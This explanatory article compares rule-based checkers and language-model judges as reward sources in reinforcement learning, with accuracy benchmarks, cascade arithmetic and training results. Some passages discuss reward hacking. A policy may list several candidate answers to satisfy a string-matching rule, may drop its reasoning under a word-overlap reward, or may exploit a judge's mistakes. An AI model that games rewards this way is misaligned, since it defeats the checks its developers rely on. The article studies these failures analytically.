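| Limit reasoning to 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384 | −6.6 points | −17.9 points |
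| Train on verdicts collected in advance | −23.3 points | −6.7 points |
| Learn only from correct verdicts | −12.1 points | about −12.6 points |

Long reasoning helped the large judge most. Training on verdicts collected in advance worked badly for the small judge, which gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time and did worse than random guessing. For the large judge, this method cut the resources needed for each training step to about a fifth, which may justify the loss of 6.7 points.

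These results may not apply to judges with reference answers, because finding a bug in a program takes more reasoning than deciding whether 45° equals π/4. But the finding that training only on correct verdicts makes a judge worse is relevant to the judge that Huang and colleagues trained, because they too discarded every verdict they considered wrong.

### Rules first, then a judge

A rule-then-judge cascade combines a judge with a rule-based checker, which examines every response first. Responses that the checker accepts get a reward of 1, and the judge decides the rest. Huang and colleagues used this design to keep the high precision of the rules while raising recall.

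Let R be the share of correct responses that the rules accept, and J the share of the remaining correct responses that the judge accepts. The recall of the cascade is

R + (1 − R) × J

If the rules accept 84% of correct responses and the judge recovers half of the rest, recall is 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 92%. Huang and colleagues give the same two percentages for the Skywork-OR1 dataset in their introduction. In their detailed results for that dataset, recall is 87.7% with Math-Verify alone and 90.3% to 97.6% with the cascades, depending on the judge.

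When a judge checks only the responses that the rules rejected, its recall (J) is usually lower than its recall on all responses, because the rules have already accepted most of the easy correct ones. On the DeepscaleR dataset, a small reasoning judge accepted 77% of all correct responses but only 50% of those that Math-Verify had rejected. Math-Verify's own recall was 93.5%, so the predicted recall of the two combined is 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.5, or about 96.8%, which is what Huang and colleagues measured. The combination did better than either checker alone because the judge recovered some answers that the rules couldn't match, and the rules accepted simple answers that the judge would have rejected after overthinking them.

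The judge receives only the responses that the rules reject, so it can only add acceptances. If a loose tolerance makes the rules accept 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, the judge can't correct the mistake. The judge's own false positives add to those of the rules. The next table follows 1,000 hypothetical responses through a cascade in which the rules accept 1% of incorrect responses and the judge accepts 2% of the incorrect ones it receives.

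| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 400 | 600 |
| Rules accept | 336 | 6 |
| Judge receives | 64 | 594 |
| Judge accepts | 32 | 12 |
| Cascade accepts | 368 | 18 |

Recall rises from 84% to 92%, but the number of false positives triples and precision falls from 98.2% to 95.3%. Even with an error rate of 2%, 12 of the 44 responses the judge accepts are false positives, because about 90% of the responses that reach it are wrong. In tests by Huang and colleagues on Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify alone had a precision of 98.8%. Precision fell to as low as 94.9% when they added a judge, although it didn't fall with the best judge.

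The effect is stronger when the policy is weak or the questions are hard. If the error rates stay the same but only 100 of the 1,000 responses are correct, the judge adds rewards for 8 correct responses and 18 incorrect ones, so most of the added rewards go to wrong answers.

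## How accurate are language-model judges on answers people have labelled?

The 2% error rate in the cascade example was an assumption. To measure a judge's actual error rate, researchers collect questions with reference answers, have several language models answer them, and ask people to mark each response right or wrong. They then run the judge on the same responses and calculate its accuracy, which is the share of its verdicts that match the human labels.

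Accuracy depends heavily on which responses the researchers include. If 709 of 1,000 responses are wrong, a program that rejects everything is 70.9% accurate and useless as a reward. Some papers therefore also report the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that rejects everything has a recall and an F1 score of 0. Scores fall sharply when researchers keep only the responses on which judges disagree, because most ordinary responses are easy to mark.

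The newest models in the tests below date from August 2025, so models released since then may do better.

### Scores by type of answer

Two unrelated benchmarks share the name *VerifyBench*. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built one of them by drawing questions from 41 sources and having 22 models answer them. A language model picked four responses to each question, two it rated correct and two it rated wrong. At least two people then labelled every response, and another person settled disagreements. The final set has 250 questions for each of four answer types. Each question has one correct and one incorrect response, so a program that rejects every response scores 50%.

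The table gives accuracy in per cent. Math-Verify is the only rule-based checker. GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b are general models prompted to act as judges. The last three rows are models trained specifically for judging: xVerify, the 7-billion-parameter judge of Su and colleagues, and CompassVerifier, trained at Shanghai AI Laboratory (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *CompassVerifier*).

| Checker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All |
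|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| xVerify (8 billion) | 93.8 | 89.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 | 92.0 |
| Judge of Su and colleagues | 96.8 | 95.4 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 94.0 |
| CompassVerifier (32 billion) | 94.2 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 89.4 | 92.6 |

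The judges score 25 to 29 points higher than Math-Verify overall, but much of that lead comes from answers Math-Verify was not built to handle. GPT-4o leads by 9 points on numbers and 15 on expressions, compared with about 40 on multiple choice and text. If Math-Verify accepted no wrong answers, its 55.0% on multiple choice means it accepted only one correct answer in ten. A short rule that compares option letters would probably do far better, so Math-Verify's overall 67.0% understates what a developer could achieve by choosing a rule for each type of answer. No simple rule is available for free text, however.

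Small general models make poor judges. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 61.0% and Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1%. Training helps a great deal at this size. The smallest xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 82.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter version scored 90.4%.

Some of the judges' remaining mistakes resemble those of rule-based verifiers. GPT-4o was only 87.1% accurate on answers with several numbers and 78.1% on equations. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a correct list because its order differed from the reference, or a correct expression because the policy hadn't simplified it.

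Without reference answers, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9% on the same test, and all but the smallest of the 12 models in this comparison lost between 6 and 19 points. This supports the argument that comparing two answers is much easier than marking a solution without a reference answer.

### Responses that divide the judges

For a harder test, Yan and colleagues generated about 1.45 million responses with 18 open models and had five strong language models judge them. They sampled 2,000 of the responses on which the judges split three to two and had people label them. After exclusions, 1,000 remained, of which 291 were correct and 709 wrong.

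| Checker | Standard set | Lead over Math-Verify | Hard set | Lead over Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | – | 76.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | +26 points | 72.6% | −3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | +29 points | 71.8% | −4 points |
| Judge of Su and colleagues | 94.0% | +27 points | 72.2% | −4 points |
| xVerify (8 billion) | 92.0% | +25 points | 83.1% | +7 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | +29 points | 87.9% | +12 points |
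| CompassVerifier (32 billion) | 92.6% | +26 points | 87.9% | +12 points |

On the hard set, the rule scores higher than GPT-4o and two other judges that had beaten it by more than 25 points. The paper's text gives 72.4% as the best score on this set, but its results table includes several higher scores.

Of the 1,000 responses, 70.9% are wrong, so a checker can score well by rejecting nearly everything. Math-Verify, the rule-based checker, gave 760 right verdicts, but it didn't become better at recognising correct answers. If it accepted no wrong answers, 709 of those verdicts were rejections, and it accepted only 51 of the 291 correct responses, or 17.5%.

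The way the responses were selected also lowers the judges' scores. For each response in the set, at least two of the five selecting models were wrong, so the five models' average accuracy at selection could not have been above 60%. In the final test it was 60.6%. Math-Verify took no part in the selection. The hard set is therefore useful for ranking judges on disputed cases, where gpt-oss-120b is clearly better than GPT-4o, but its scores do not estimate how often a judge errs during training.

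### How well trained judges transfer

Judges score highest in their developers' own tests. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues tested their judge, xVerify, on 6,122 responses similar to its training data and on 6,468 from seven unseen datasets. People labelled all the responses collected for these two sets before more examples were added by rewriting. Every version of xVerify had an accuracy and an F1 score above 95% on both sets. Even the smallest version beat every other checker in the comparison except GPT-4o.

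Liu and colleagues built a harder test, VerifierBench, from more than 1.3 million responses by over 50 models. They discarded responses on which three Qwen2.5 models gave the same verdict. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, then judged each remaining response with several prompts. If its verdicts agreed, the response went into the training data for CompassVerifier. People labelled the other responses, mostly for the test set.

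On this test, the 8-billion-parameter xVerify was 80.8% accurate, GPT-4o 76.4% and GPT-4.1 81.1%. CompassVerifier reached 85.0% with 3 billion parameters and 90.8% with 32 billion, but it probably benefited from training data that came from the same collection as the test. On the standard set of Yan and colleagues, the largest CompassVerifier scored slightly below GPT-4o and more than 3 points below Qwen3-32B, neither of which had special training. It tied for first place on their hard set, so training on difficult cases seems to have helped it mainly with such cases.

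Mathematics was the hardest subject in VerifierBench. The largest CompassVerifier was 84.1% accurate there, compared with 95.1% on general knowledge questions. GPT-4o was 63.9% accurate in mathematics, with an F1 score of only 34.9%. Multiple choice was the easiest answer type. Sequences, where the judge has to match several elements one by one, were especially hard, and none of the competing models of similar size had an F1 score above 40% on them.

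Some verdicts in VerifierBench depend on the wording of the question. For example, if the question asks for a simplified expression, an equivalent but unsimplified one is wrong. A judge that sees only the model's answer and the reference answer would accept it, as would a rule that uses computer algebra. Liu and colleagues left out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with an unclear tolerance, so the scores don't measure how well judges handle the rounding problems that make rules difficult to write.

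A judge's accuracy can depend as much on its prompt as on its model. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the hard set from Yan and colleagues. It scored 78.5% with Liu and colleagues' prompt and about 15 points less with the benchmark's prompt. xVerify and Su and colleagues' judge couldn't follow the benchmark's prompt at all. Even with its own prompt, Su and colleagues' judge scored 82.4% in one paper and 72.2% in the other. Developers who change a judge's prompt should therefore test the judge again.

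### Expert-level science

The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has much longer responses. It contains 3,989 questions from university courses and academic competitions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered all of them, averaging 4,553 tokens per response. Two people labelled each response and a third reviewed the labels. They judged 45% of the responses correct.

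The table compares the accuracy and recall of a trained judge, the 8-billion-parameter xVerify, with those of a general model, Qwen3-14B. Both received the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens. The researchers did not test a rule-based checker, so these results can't show whether judges beat rules.

| Subject | xVerify accuracy | xVerify recall | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Qwen3-14B recall |
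|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.6% | 55.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Chemistry | 96.3% | 96.5% | 92.6% | 95.9% |
| Biology | 89.2% | 91.1% | 84.3% | 92.9% |
| Physics | 92.6% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Overall | 90.1% | 85.5% | 91.1% | 93.7% |

xVerify and Qwen3-14B have nearly the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes. If 45% of the responses are correct, the overall figures imply that xVerify rejected about 15% of correct responses and accepted about 6% of wrong ones, while Qwen3-14B rejected about 6% and accepted about 11%. In mathematics, xVerify rejected 44% of correct responses, which is a serious weakness in a judge meant to recover correct answers that rules miss.

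When Li and colleagues limited the output to eight tokens, Qwen3-14B never produced a verdict because it reasons first. The limit hardly affected xVerify, which gives its verdict directly.

### Do judges accept too much or too little?

A single accuracy figure can hide a strong bias towards accepting or rejecting answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that judges are biased towards accepting. They cite *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. On the same problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

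These rates look incompatible with the accuracies above 90% in other tests. If p is the share of responses that are correct, the judge's accuracy is

0.838p + 0.664(1 − p)

This judge's accuracy is 75.1% with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, and would be only 83.8% even if every response were correct. Changing the mix of responses can't raise it to the 93% that GPT-4o scored on the standard set of Yan and colleagues, so the judge or the responses must differ in some other way.

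The most likely explanation is the choice of judge. In their training experiments, Cai and colleagues used TinyV, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge that Xu and colleagues developed, so the rates may well be those of a small model. An accuracy of about 75% on a balanced set would be normal for a model of that size. TinyV is also meant to recover correct answers that rules have rejected, and training for this could make a judge accept too many wrong answers.

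MATH-500's answers are also unusually easy for a rule to compare, so a judge can add little. With the rates above, the rule would be 94.8% accurate on a balanced set, whereas Math-Verify was 85.6% accurate on Yan and colleagues' numerical answers.

But some small judges lean towards rejection. Huang and colleagues tested general models on mathematics answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, about 17% of which were correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 84% precision and 51% recall. Out of 1,000 such answers, it would accept about 87 of the 170 correct ones and 17 of the 830 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 2%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family had a false-positive rate of about 6% by the same calculation. These judges compared two short answers and reasoned before giving a verdict.

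Special training can raise recall on these answers without lowering precision. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify had a precision of 90% and a recall of 78%, while another trained judge, general-verifier, reached 90% and 86% with only 1.5 billion parameters. But xVerify was the stricter judge in Li and colleagues' tests. Gupta and Joshi also cite an extremely strict reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones in a test with artificially corrupted answers.

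A judge's lean toward accepting or rejecting answers can change with its settings. Li and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a recall of 93.7% with an eight-token limit and 75.9% with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, at nearly the same accuracy. These recall figures are somewhat uncertain because the values for two of the xVerify models are swapped between the tables for the two settings.

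In the earlier example of a rule-then-judge cascade, a judge with the error rates from MATH-500 would accept 54 of the 64 correct responses it received. It would also accept 200 of the 594 wrong ones, instead of 12. The cascade's precision would fall from 95.3% to about 65%.

### How reliable are the labels?

Human labelling is slow, so many studies use another language model for most of the work, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. They compared its labels with people's on 1,000 responses using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

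κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of responses on which the markers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each accepted the same number of responses but chose them at random. Suppose two markers each accept 700 of 1,000 responses. By chance, both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so pₑ is 0.58. If they agree on 970 responses, kappa is (0.97 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.93. If each had accepted 950 responses, the same 97% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.68, because they would agree on 90.5% of responses by chance.

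GPT-4o's agreement with people is high, with a kappa of 0.93. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.88 to 0.92 among their human markers, although their questions were harder and they may have used a different measure. GPT-4o is a reasonable substitute for a person when judging ordinary mathematics answers.

Agreement on a typical sample is weaker evidence of accuracy on difficult answers, because few answers in the sample are difficult. GPT-4o was 72.6% accurate on the hard set of Yan and colleagues. The recall figures for judges in Huang and colleagues come from answers that a rule had already failed to match, and GPT-4o is probably wrong more often on these than on the full sample. If a judge was trained on GPT-4o's labels, as xVerify partly was, a test that uses GPT-4o's labels will count any mistakes the judge shares with GPT-4o as correct.

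### Why a panel of judges adds less than expected

Taking the majority verdict of several judges may reduce errors. If nine judges each made mistakes on 10% of responses, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong less than once in 1,000 responses, but if all nine made mistakes on the same responses, it would still be wrong 10% of the time.

Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry only about two effective votes, meaning they provide about as much information as two independent judges. A common formula for the effective number of votes among n judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By that formula, two effective votes correspond to a correlation of about 0.44. Running all nine judges would cost several times as much as running two independent ones.

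Tests built from disagreements can't detect errors that all the judges share. Liu and colleagues removed cases on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed, treating them as easy, but models from one family may also agree on a wrong verdict. The hard set of Yan and colleagues also excluded any response that all five models used for selection misjudged. Finding such errors requires people to label responses on which the judges agree.

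## Does training with a judge give better models than training with rules?

A judge that marks labelled answers accurately may still be a poor source of rewards, so researchers also compare checkers by training with them. They train the same starting model twice, on the same questions and with the same algorithm, and change only the checker. Then they test both trained models on new questions. The checker used to mark the test answers can favour the model that was trained with a similar one.

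### The largest reported gains

Su and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each of their two collections, one of school mathematics and one of college subjects. They repeated the comparison with three algorithms, REINFORCE, REINFORCE++ and RLOO. In their set-up, all three make responses with above-average rewards more likely, as GRPO does.

The table gives the percentage of test questions that each policy answered correctly. Before training, the model scored 43.4% on the mathematics questions and 15.0% on the college questions. The judge is the paper's trained 7-billion-parameter model.

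| Algorithm | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, judge | College, rule | College, judge | College, judge with soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 57.2 | 62.5 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 56.5 | 62.0 | 25.0 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 58.5 | 63.0 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

The widest gap on the college questions, 31.2% against 24.2%, reflects both the switch from a rule to a judge and the switch from binary to soft rewards. When both the judge and the rule gave binary rewards, the gap was 3.1 points. Soft rewards added 3.9 points with REINFORCE and 1.9 with RLOO, but nothing with REINFORCE++. With binary rewards only, the judge's advantage was 1.8 to 4.1 points on the college questions and 4.5 to 5.5 points in mathematics.

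Su and colleagues report one score for each combination, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. A second experiment, which used RLOO, the same judge and binary rewards, gives some idea. Its policies scored 30.8% on the college questions after training on 20,000 questions and 32.4% after training on 40,000. The score in the table, from 30,000 questions, should fall between these, but it is 28.1%, almost 3 points below the lower one. If chance or a difference in settings can change a score that much, an advantage of 1.8 to 4.1 points is unreliable. The mathematics scores are more consistent, at 63.0% for the policy in the table and 63.4% and 64.1% for the other two.

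The judge also has to be good. With an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached only 58.8% in mathematics, barely more than the best result with the rule. It reached 62.7% with the 72-billion-parameter judge.

The gap was wider on two collections that Su and colleagues had not used to train their judge. On NaturalReasoning, the policy scored 39.8% after training with the judge and 29.4% after training with the rule. On WebInstruct, the scores were 44.0% and 33.9%.

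### A weak rule

The rule in these experiments only checked whether the response contained the reference answer. Su and colleagues also placed no requirements on the format of responses, because they wanted a method that works without them. That choice suits a judge better than a rule, since the mathematics reference answers are often long and a correct response will rarely repeat one word for word.

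Even so, training with this rule gave most of the improvement that training with the judge did. With RLOO, the policy gained 15.1 points in mathematics from the rule and 19.6 from the judge. On the college questions, it gained 11.3 from the rule and 13.1 from the judge. A rule that extracted the answer and parsed the mathematics would probably have narrowed the gap, but Su and colleagues did not test one.

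They did test a soft version of the rule, based on the Jaccard similarity between the answer and the reference:

J = (words that appear in both) / (different words that appear in either)

Suppose the reference is "12" and a correct answer explains the result in 40 different words, one of which is "12". That answer gets a reward of 1/40, or 0.025, while the single word "12" gets 1. After training with this reward, the policy scored 41.7% to 46.2% in mathematics, close to where it started. Su and colleagues suggest that the extra words in correct answers lowered their rewards. The policy may also have learned to leave out its reasoning, since each additional word lowers the reward.

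### Why the rule got worse with more data

Su and colleagues next increased the training data to 100,000 questions, using RLOO and binary rewards. The scores are again percentages.

| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, judge | College, rule | College, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 40,000 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
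| 80,000 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

The researchers conclude that judges make better use of more data than rules do. On the college questions, the policy trained with the rule lost nearly all its gains. In mathematics, by contrast, the policy trained with the rule trailed the one trained with the judge by only half a point at 60,000 questions, before its score fell sharply.

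A rule that misses some correct answers should slow learning. A policy that gets steadily worse has more likely found a way to earn rewards without answering correctly, and an obvious way under this rule is to list several possible answers. If the question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and the reference is "vitamin C", an answer that lists vitamin A, vitamin B, vitamin C and vitamin D contains the reference and earns a reward of 1. The judge is instructed to reject ambiguous answers, so it would give the same list 0. This explanation is a conjecture, because Su and colleagues did not give a cause for the decline. They say it happened as training continued, so the five scores in a column may also come from successive points in one run. If so, a single failed run could account for the whole decline.

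Other experiments suggest that not all rules cause the decline. Huang and colleagues trained the same starting model on mathematics with Math-Verify, which parses answers before comparing them. By update 450, at 1,024 questions per update, the policy had answered about 460,000 questions, counting repeats. GPT-4o graded samples of the policy's responses throughout training, and its grades stayed close to the rule's rewards. Neither the rewards nor the test scores collapsed. The result in the table is therefore evidence against searching for the reference as a string, but it provides little evidence about rules that parse answers.

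### The judge's teacher marked the test

Su and colleagues trained their judge on the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter model and used the same model to grade the test answers. If both models wrongly accept a certain kind of answer, training with the judge makes such answers more common, and the test counts them as correct. The policy trained with the rule gets no comparable benefit.

Su and colleagues checked the marking by comparing it with GPT-4o's. Agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the college questions. But if both models accept 60% of mathematics answers, a kappa of 0.86 means that they disagree on about 7% of them, which is more than the advantage of about 5 points from training with the judge. These disagreements could produce part of that advantage. They are unlikely to produce all of it, because nearly all of them would have to favour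 the policy trained with the judge. Agreement may also be lower on responses from a policy that has adapted to one judge over thousands of questions.

Another result suggests that the scores depend on how a response is written. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a much larger model trained to reason, was marked correct on only 27.6% of the elementary-school questions, compared with 43.1% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter policy. The marking is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the questions. It considers only the last non-blank line of a response, so a model that ends with a remark instead of a full answer loses the mark. Su and colleagues take the low scores of strong models as a sign that their questions are hard, but elementary arithmetic is unlikely to be hard for a model that Huang and colleagues describe as exceptional at mathematical reasoning.

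The judge that gave the rewards also read only that line, so it gave the policy a stronger incentive than the rule did to put its complete answer there. Some of the judge's advantage therefore probably comes from better presentation. That has some value to users, but RLVR is supposed to improve reasoning.

### Judges added to stronger rules

Two other groups tested rule-then-judge cascades built on a rule that parses mathematics. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify alone and with various judges added. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics, with Prime Verifier alone and with their judge, TinyV, added. Both groups used GRPO with eight responses per question.

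| Training questions | Added judge | Test | Rule alone | Rule and judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | Untrained reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | Six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0% | 57.3% | 2.3 |
| DeepscaleR | general-verifier | Six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0% | 57.0% | 2.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | general-verifier | Six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7% | 60.6% | 1.9 |
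| WebInstruct-Verified | general-verifier | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.4% | 45.0% | 3.6 |
| Big-Math, general policy | TinyV | Four mathematics benchmarks | 51.8% | 54.5% | 2.6 |
| Big-Math, mathematics policy | TinyV | Four mathematics benchmarks | 57.2% | 60.0% | 2.8 |

In mathematics, these gains are about half as large as those of Su and colleagues. The first three rows are the best evidence that a judge helps at all when the rule is good. Huang and colleagues based their test script on the rule-based Qwen-Math evaluation code, so the marking probably didn't favour the policies trained with a judge. They also found that longer training did not close the gap.

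The size of the gain is less certain, because results vary a lot between benchmarks. In the first row, the 2024 AIME score rose from 15.3% to 20.4%, and the score on Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems, rose from 37.5% to 41.2%. These two tests account for nearly two-thirds of the average gain, while GSM8K and OlympiadBench scores changed by half a point or less. The AIME has only 30 questions, although averaging over 32 attempts at each one removes some of the noise. On Skywork-OR1, the policy trained with the judge scored 3.3 points lower than the one trained with the rule on Minerva Math, but 6.6 points higher on AMC23, another competition test. Huang and colleagues also used the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) from each run, which tends to inflate every score in the table.

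In another run on DeepscaleR, they added the 3-billion-parameter xVerify to Math-Verify. The policy scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 20.4% with the untrained judge and 15.3% with the rule alone. This is encouraging for xVerify, which Chen and colleagues designed for evaluating models, but the comparison uses only those 30 questions.

The general science result has a similar weakness. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a gain of 3.6 points is about seven more correct answers. Its questions are multiple choice, so they are easy to mark without a judge. But general-verifier and the WebInstruct-Verified training questions both come from the *General-Reasoner* project, so during training the judge was probably marking the kind of answer it handles best. Another judge might recover fewer correct answers from the same data.

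### Where TinyV's gains come from

The averages for TinyV combine four tests. A language model marked one of them, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from 250 questions whose answers are hard for rules to check. Prime Verifier, the rule-based checker used in training, marked the other three. The table gives the gain from adding TinyV, in percentage points.

| Test | Marked by | General policy | Mathematics policy |
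|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | Language model | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH-500 | Rule | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | Rule | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Rule | +0.8 | −1.0 |

Excluding HardVerify-Math, the average gain is 0.2 points for the general policy and 1.6 for the mathematics policy. Most of the mathematics policy's gain comes from AMC, where it scores 4.8 points higher. Judging from the scores, AMC has about 83 questions, so this is a difference of four correct answers.

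This result could mean that training with TinyV helped the policy solve more of the problems whose answers rules can't check, which is TinyV's purpose. Tests marked by a rule can't show that improvement. It could also mean that the policy learned to write answers in forms that language models accept. TinyV was trained on labels from language models, so marking HardVerify-Math with a language model could favour its policy, just as marking the other tests with Prime Verifier could favour the policy trained on Prime Verifier's rewards. Having people mark the same answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

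The training data also favoured the judge. Xu and colleagues chose 5,000 difficult questions from Big-Math that had already produced false negatives, so TinyV had far more to correct than it would in an ordinary dataset.

They also trained policies with Prime Verifier on 5,000 DeepscaleR questions with simple answers. The general policy averaged 49.2%, compared with 51.8% when trained with Prime Verifier on the Big-Math questions and 54.5% when TinyV was added. Switching to the Big-Math questions, which have harder answers, raised the average about as much as adding the judge did. For the mathematics policy, the switch added only 0.5 points and the judge 2.8. A judge may therefore be useful partly because it lets developers keep questions they would otherwise discard. A comparison on a fixed set of questions misses this benefit if the developers have already removed the ones that rules can't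 check.

### Why a more accurate checker can make little difference

On labelled tests with several answer types, judges beat Math-Verify by 25 points or more, but models trained with judges score only about two points higher in mathematics. One reason is that the two checkers rarely disagree on the training questions. Huang and colleagues found that adding the untrained judge to Math-Verify on DeepscaleR raised recall by only 3.3 points and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. If half of 1,000 responses are correct, the combination rewards about 16 more correct responses and 4 or 5 more wrong ones than Math-Verify alone, and the other 98% of rewards are the same.

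A policy can also learn from a checker that misses many correct responses. Suppose that four of eight responses are correct. A perfect checker gives each correct response a GRPO advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the advantages of the correct responses total +4. A rule with a recall of 50% might accept only two of the correct responses. Those two get +1.73 each, and the other six, including the two correct ones that the rule rejected, get −0.58 each. The advantages of the four correct responses now total about +2.3, so the update still favours correct responses over wrong ones, but a little under 60% as strongly as with the perfect checker.

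This fits the general science result. Math-Verify marked only 47% of correct responses to the WebInstruct-Verified questions as correct, but training with it still raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 36.4% to 41.4%.

The loss is greater when the rule rejects every correct response to a question, because the whole group then gets zero advantage. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response to about 50% of the questions that Xu and colleagues used, compared with 35% under their language-model labels. A good judge would have made another 15% of the questions useful for training. This may explain how changing a small share of rewards can produce a measurable gain. The gap in useful questions narrowed later in training, so a judge may speed up early learning more than it raises the final score.

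The benchmarks also limit how much of the gain from training with a judge can be measured. Most mathematics benchmarks use questions with short answers that rules can mark, and rules already give good rewards for such questions during training. A model that improved only at questions whose answers are long or written in words would score about the same on these benchmarks as before.

Beyond a certain point, a more accurate judge may not produce a better model. Accuracy on labelled answers is useful for rejecting bad judges, but it is a poor guide for choosing between reasonably good ones. General-verifier accepted 80% of the correct DeepscaleR responses that Math-Verify had rejected, while the untrained judge accepted 50%. General-verifier was also more precise, at 90% against 70%. But the policy trained with it averaged 57.0%, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the untrained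 judge. Huang and colleagues also trained a third judge, which was more accurate than the untrained one on most of their datasets. The policy trained with that judge reached only 55.6%, because the policy learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Results by type of task

For mathematics with short answers, adding a judge to a rule that parses expressions probably gives a small gain of about two points on average. This estimate comes from runs with two training sets and different judges, and the average score rose in every comparison. None of the experiments tested whole-number answers separately, but a judge has little to add there because a properly configured rule makes few mistakes.

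It is fairly clear that training with a judge gives better models than training with rules, but not how much better. The gain is probably larger for answers in sentences or with several parts, because rules can't match them reliably. Su and colleagues measured differences of about 2 to 10 points between models trained with their judge and models trained with their rule, using binary rewards and 30,000 training questions. Those figures may not hold for rules in general, because their rule was very basic and the judge's teacher model marked the tests. A better experiment would compare the judge with a rule that extracts and parses answers, and would have people or an unrelated model mark the tests.

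In general science, training with a judge has not yet been shown to give better models than training with a good rule. A judge could improve substantially on a rule that misses more than half of the correct answers, but the direct evidence is limited to one comparison and about seven test questions.

Every policy in these experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and most of the judges also came from Qwen models. Researchers have found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, so a two-point difference between two Qwen runs is weak evidence about what would happen with another model family. The results may also depend on model size. Huang and colleagues found that rules miss more correct answers from stronger policies, so a judge would have more correct answers to recover. But a stronger policy may also be better at exploiting the judge,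 and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

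## How do a checker's errors change what the policy learns?

GRPO computes each response's advantage relative to the rest of its group, so one mistaken verdict changes the advantages of all the other responses. The effect over a whole run depends on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### One mistake in a group of eight

Three of the eight responses to the question about three coin tosses were correct. The table compares the responses' advantages under a perfect checker and under a checker that makes one mistake.

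| | No mistake | Checker rejects a correct response | Checker accepts a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged response | – | −0.58 instead of +1.29 | +1.00 instead of −0.77 |
| Other correct responses | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Other wrong responses | −0.77 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Total for the three correct responses | +3.87 | +2.89 | +3.00 |

Either mistake reduces the total push towards correct responses by about a quarter. The false negative makes one correct response less likely, but it gives the other two a larger boost and makes no wrong response more likely. The false positive gives a wrong response the same advantage as the correct ones.

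One mistake by the checker has little effect because a single update changes the policy very little. Mistakes on different kinds of responses also partly cancel out. But if the checker always accepts the same kind of wrong response, the policy produces it more often, and the checker then repeats the mistake more often.

### How much signal random errors leave

Suppose that a checker accepts a share α of wrong responses and rejects a share β of correct ones, and that these mistakes are random. A correct response then earns 1 − β on average, and a wrong one earns α. The difference between them is

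J = 1 − α − β

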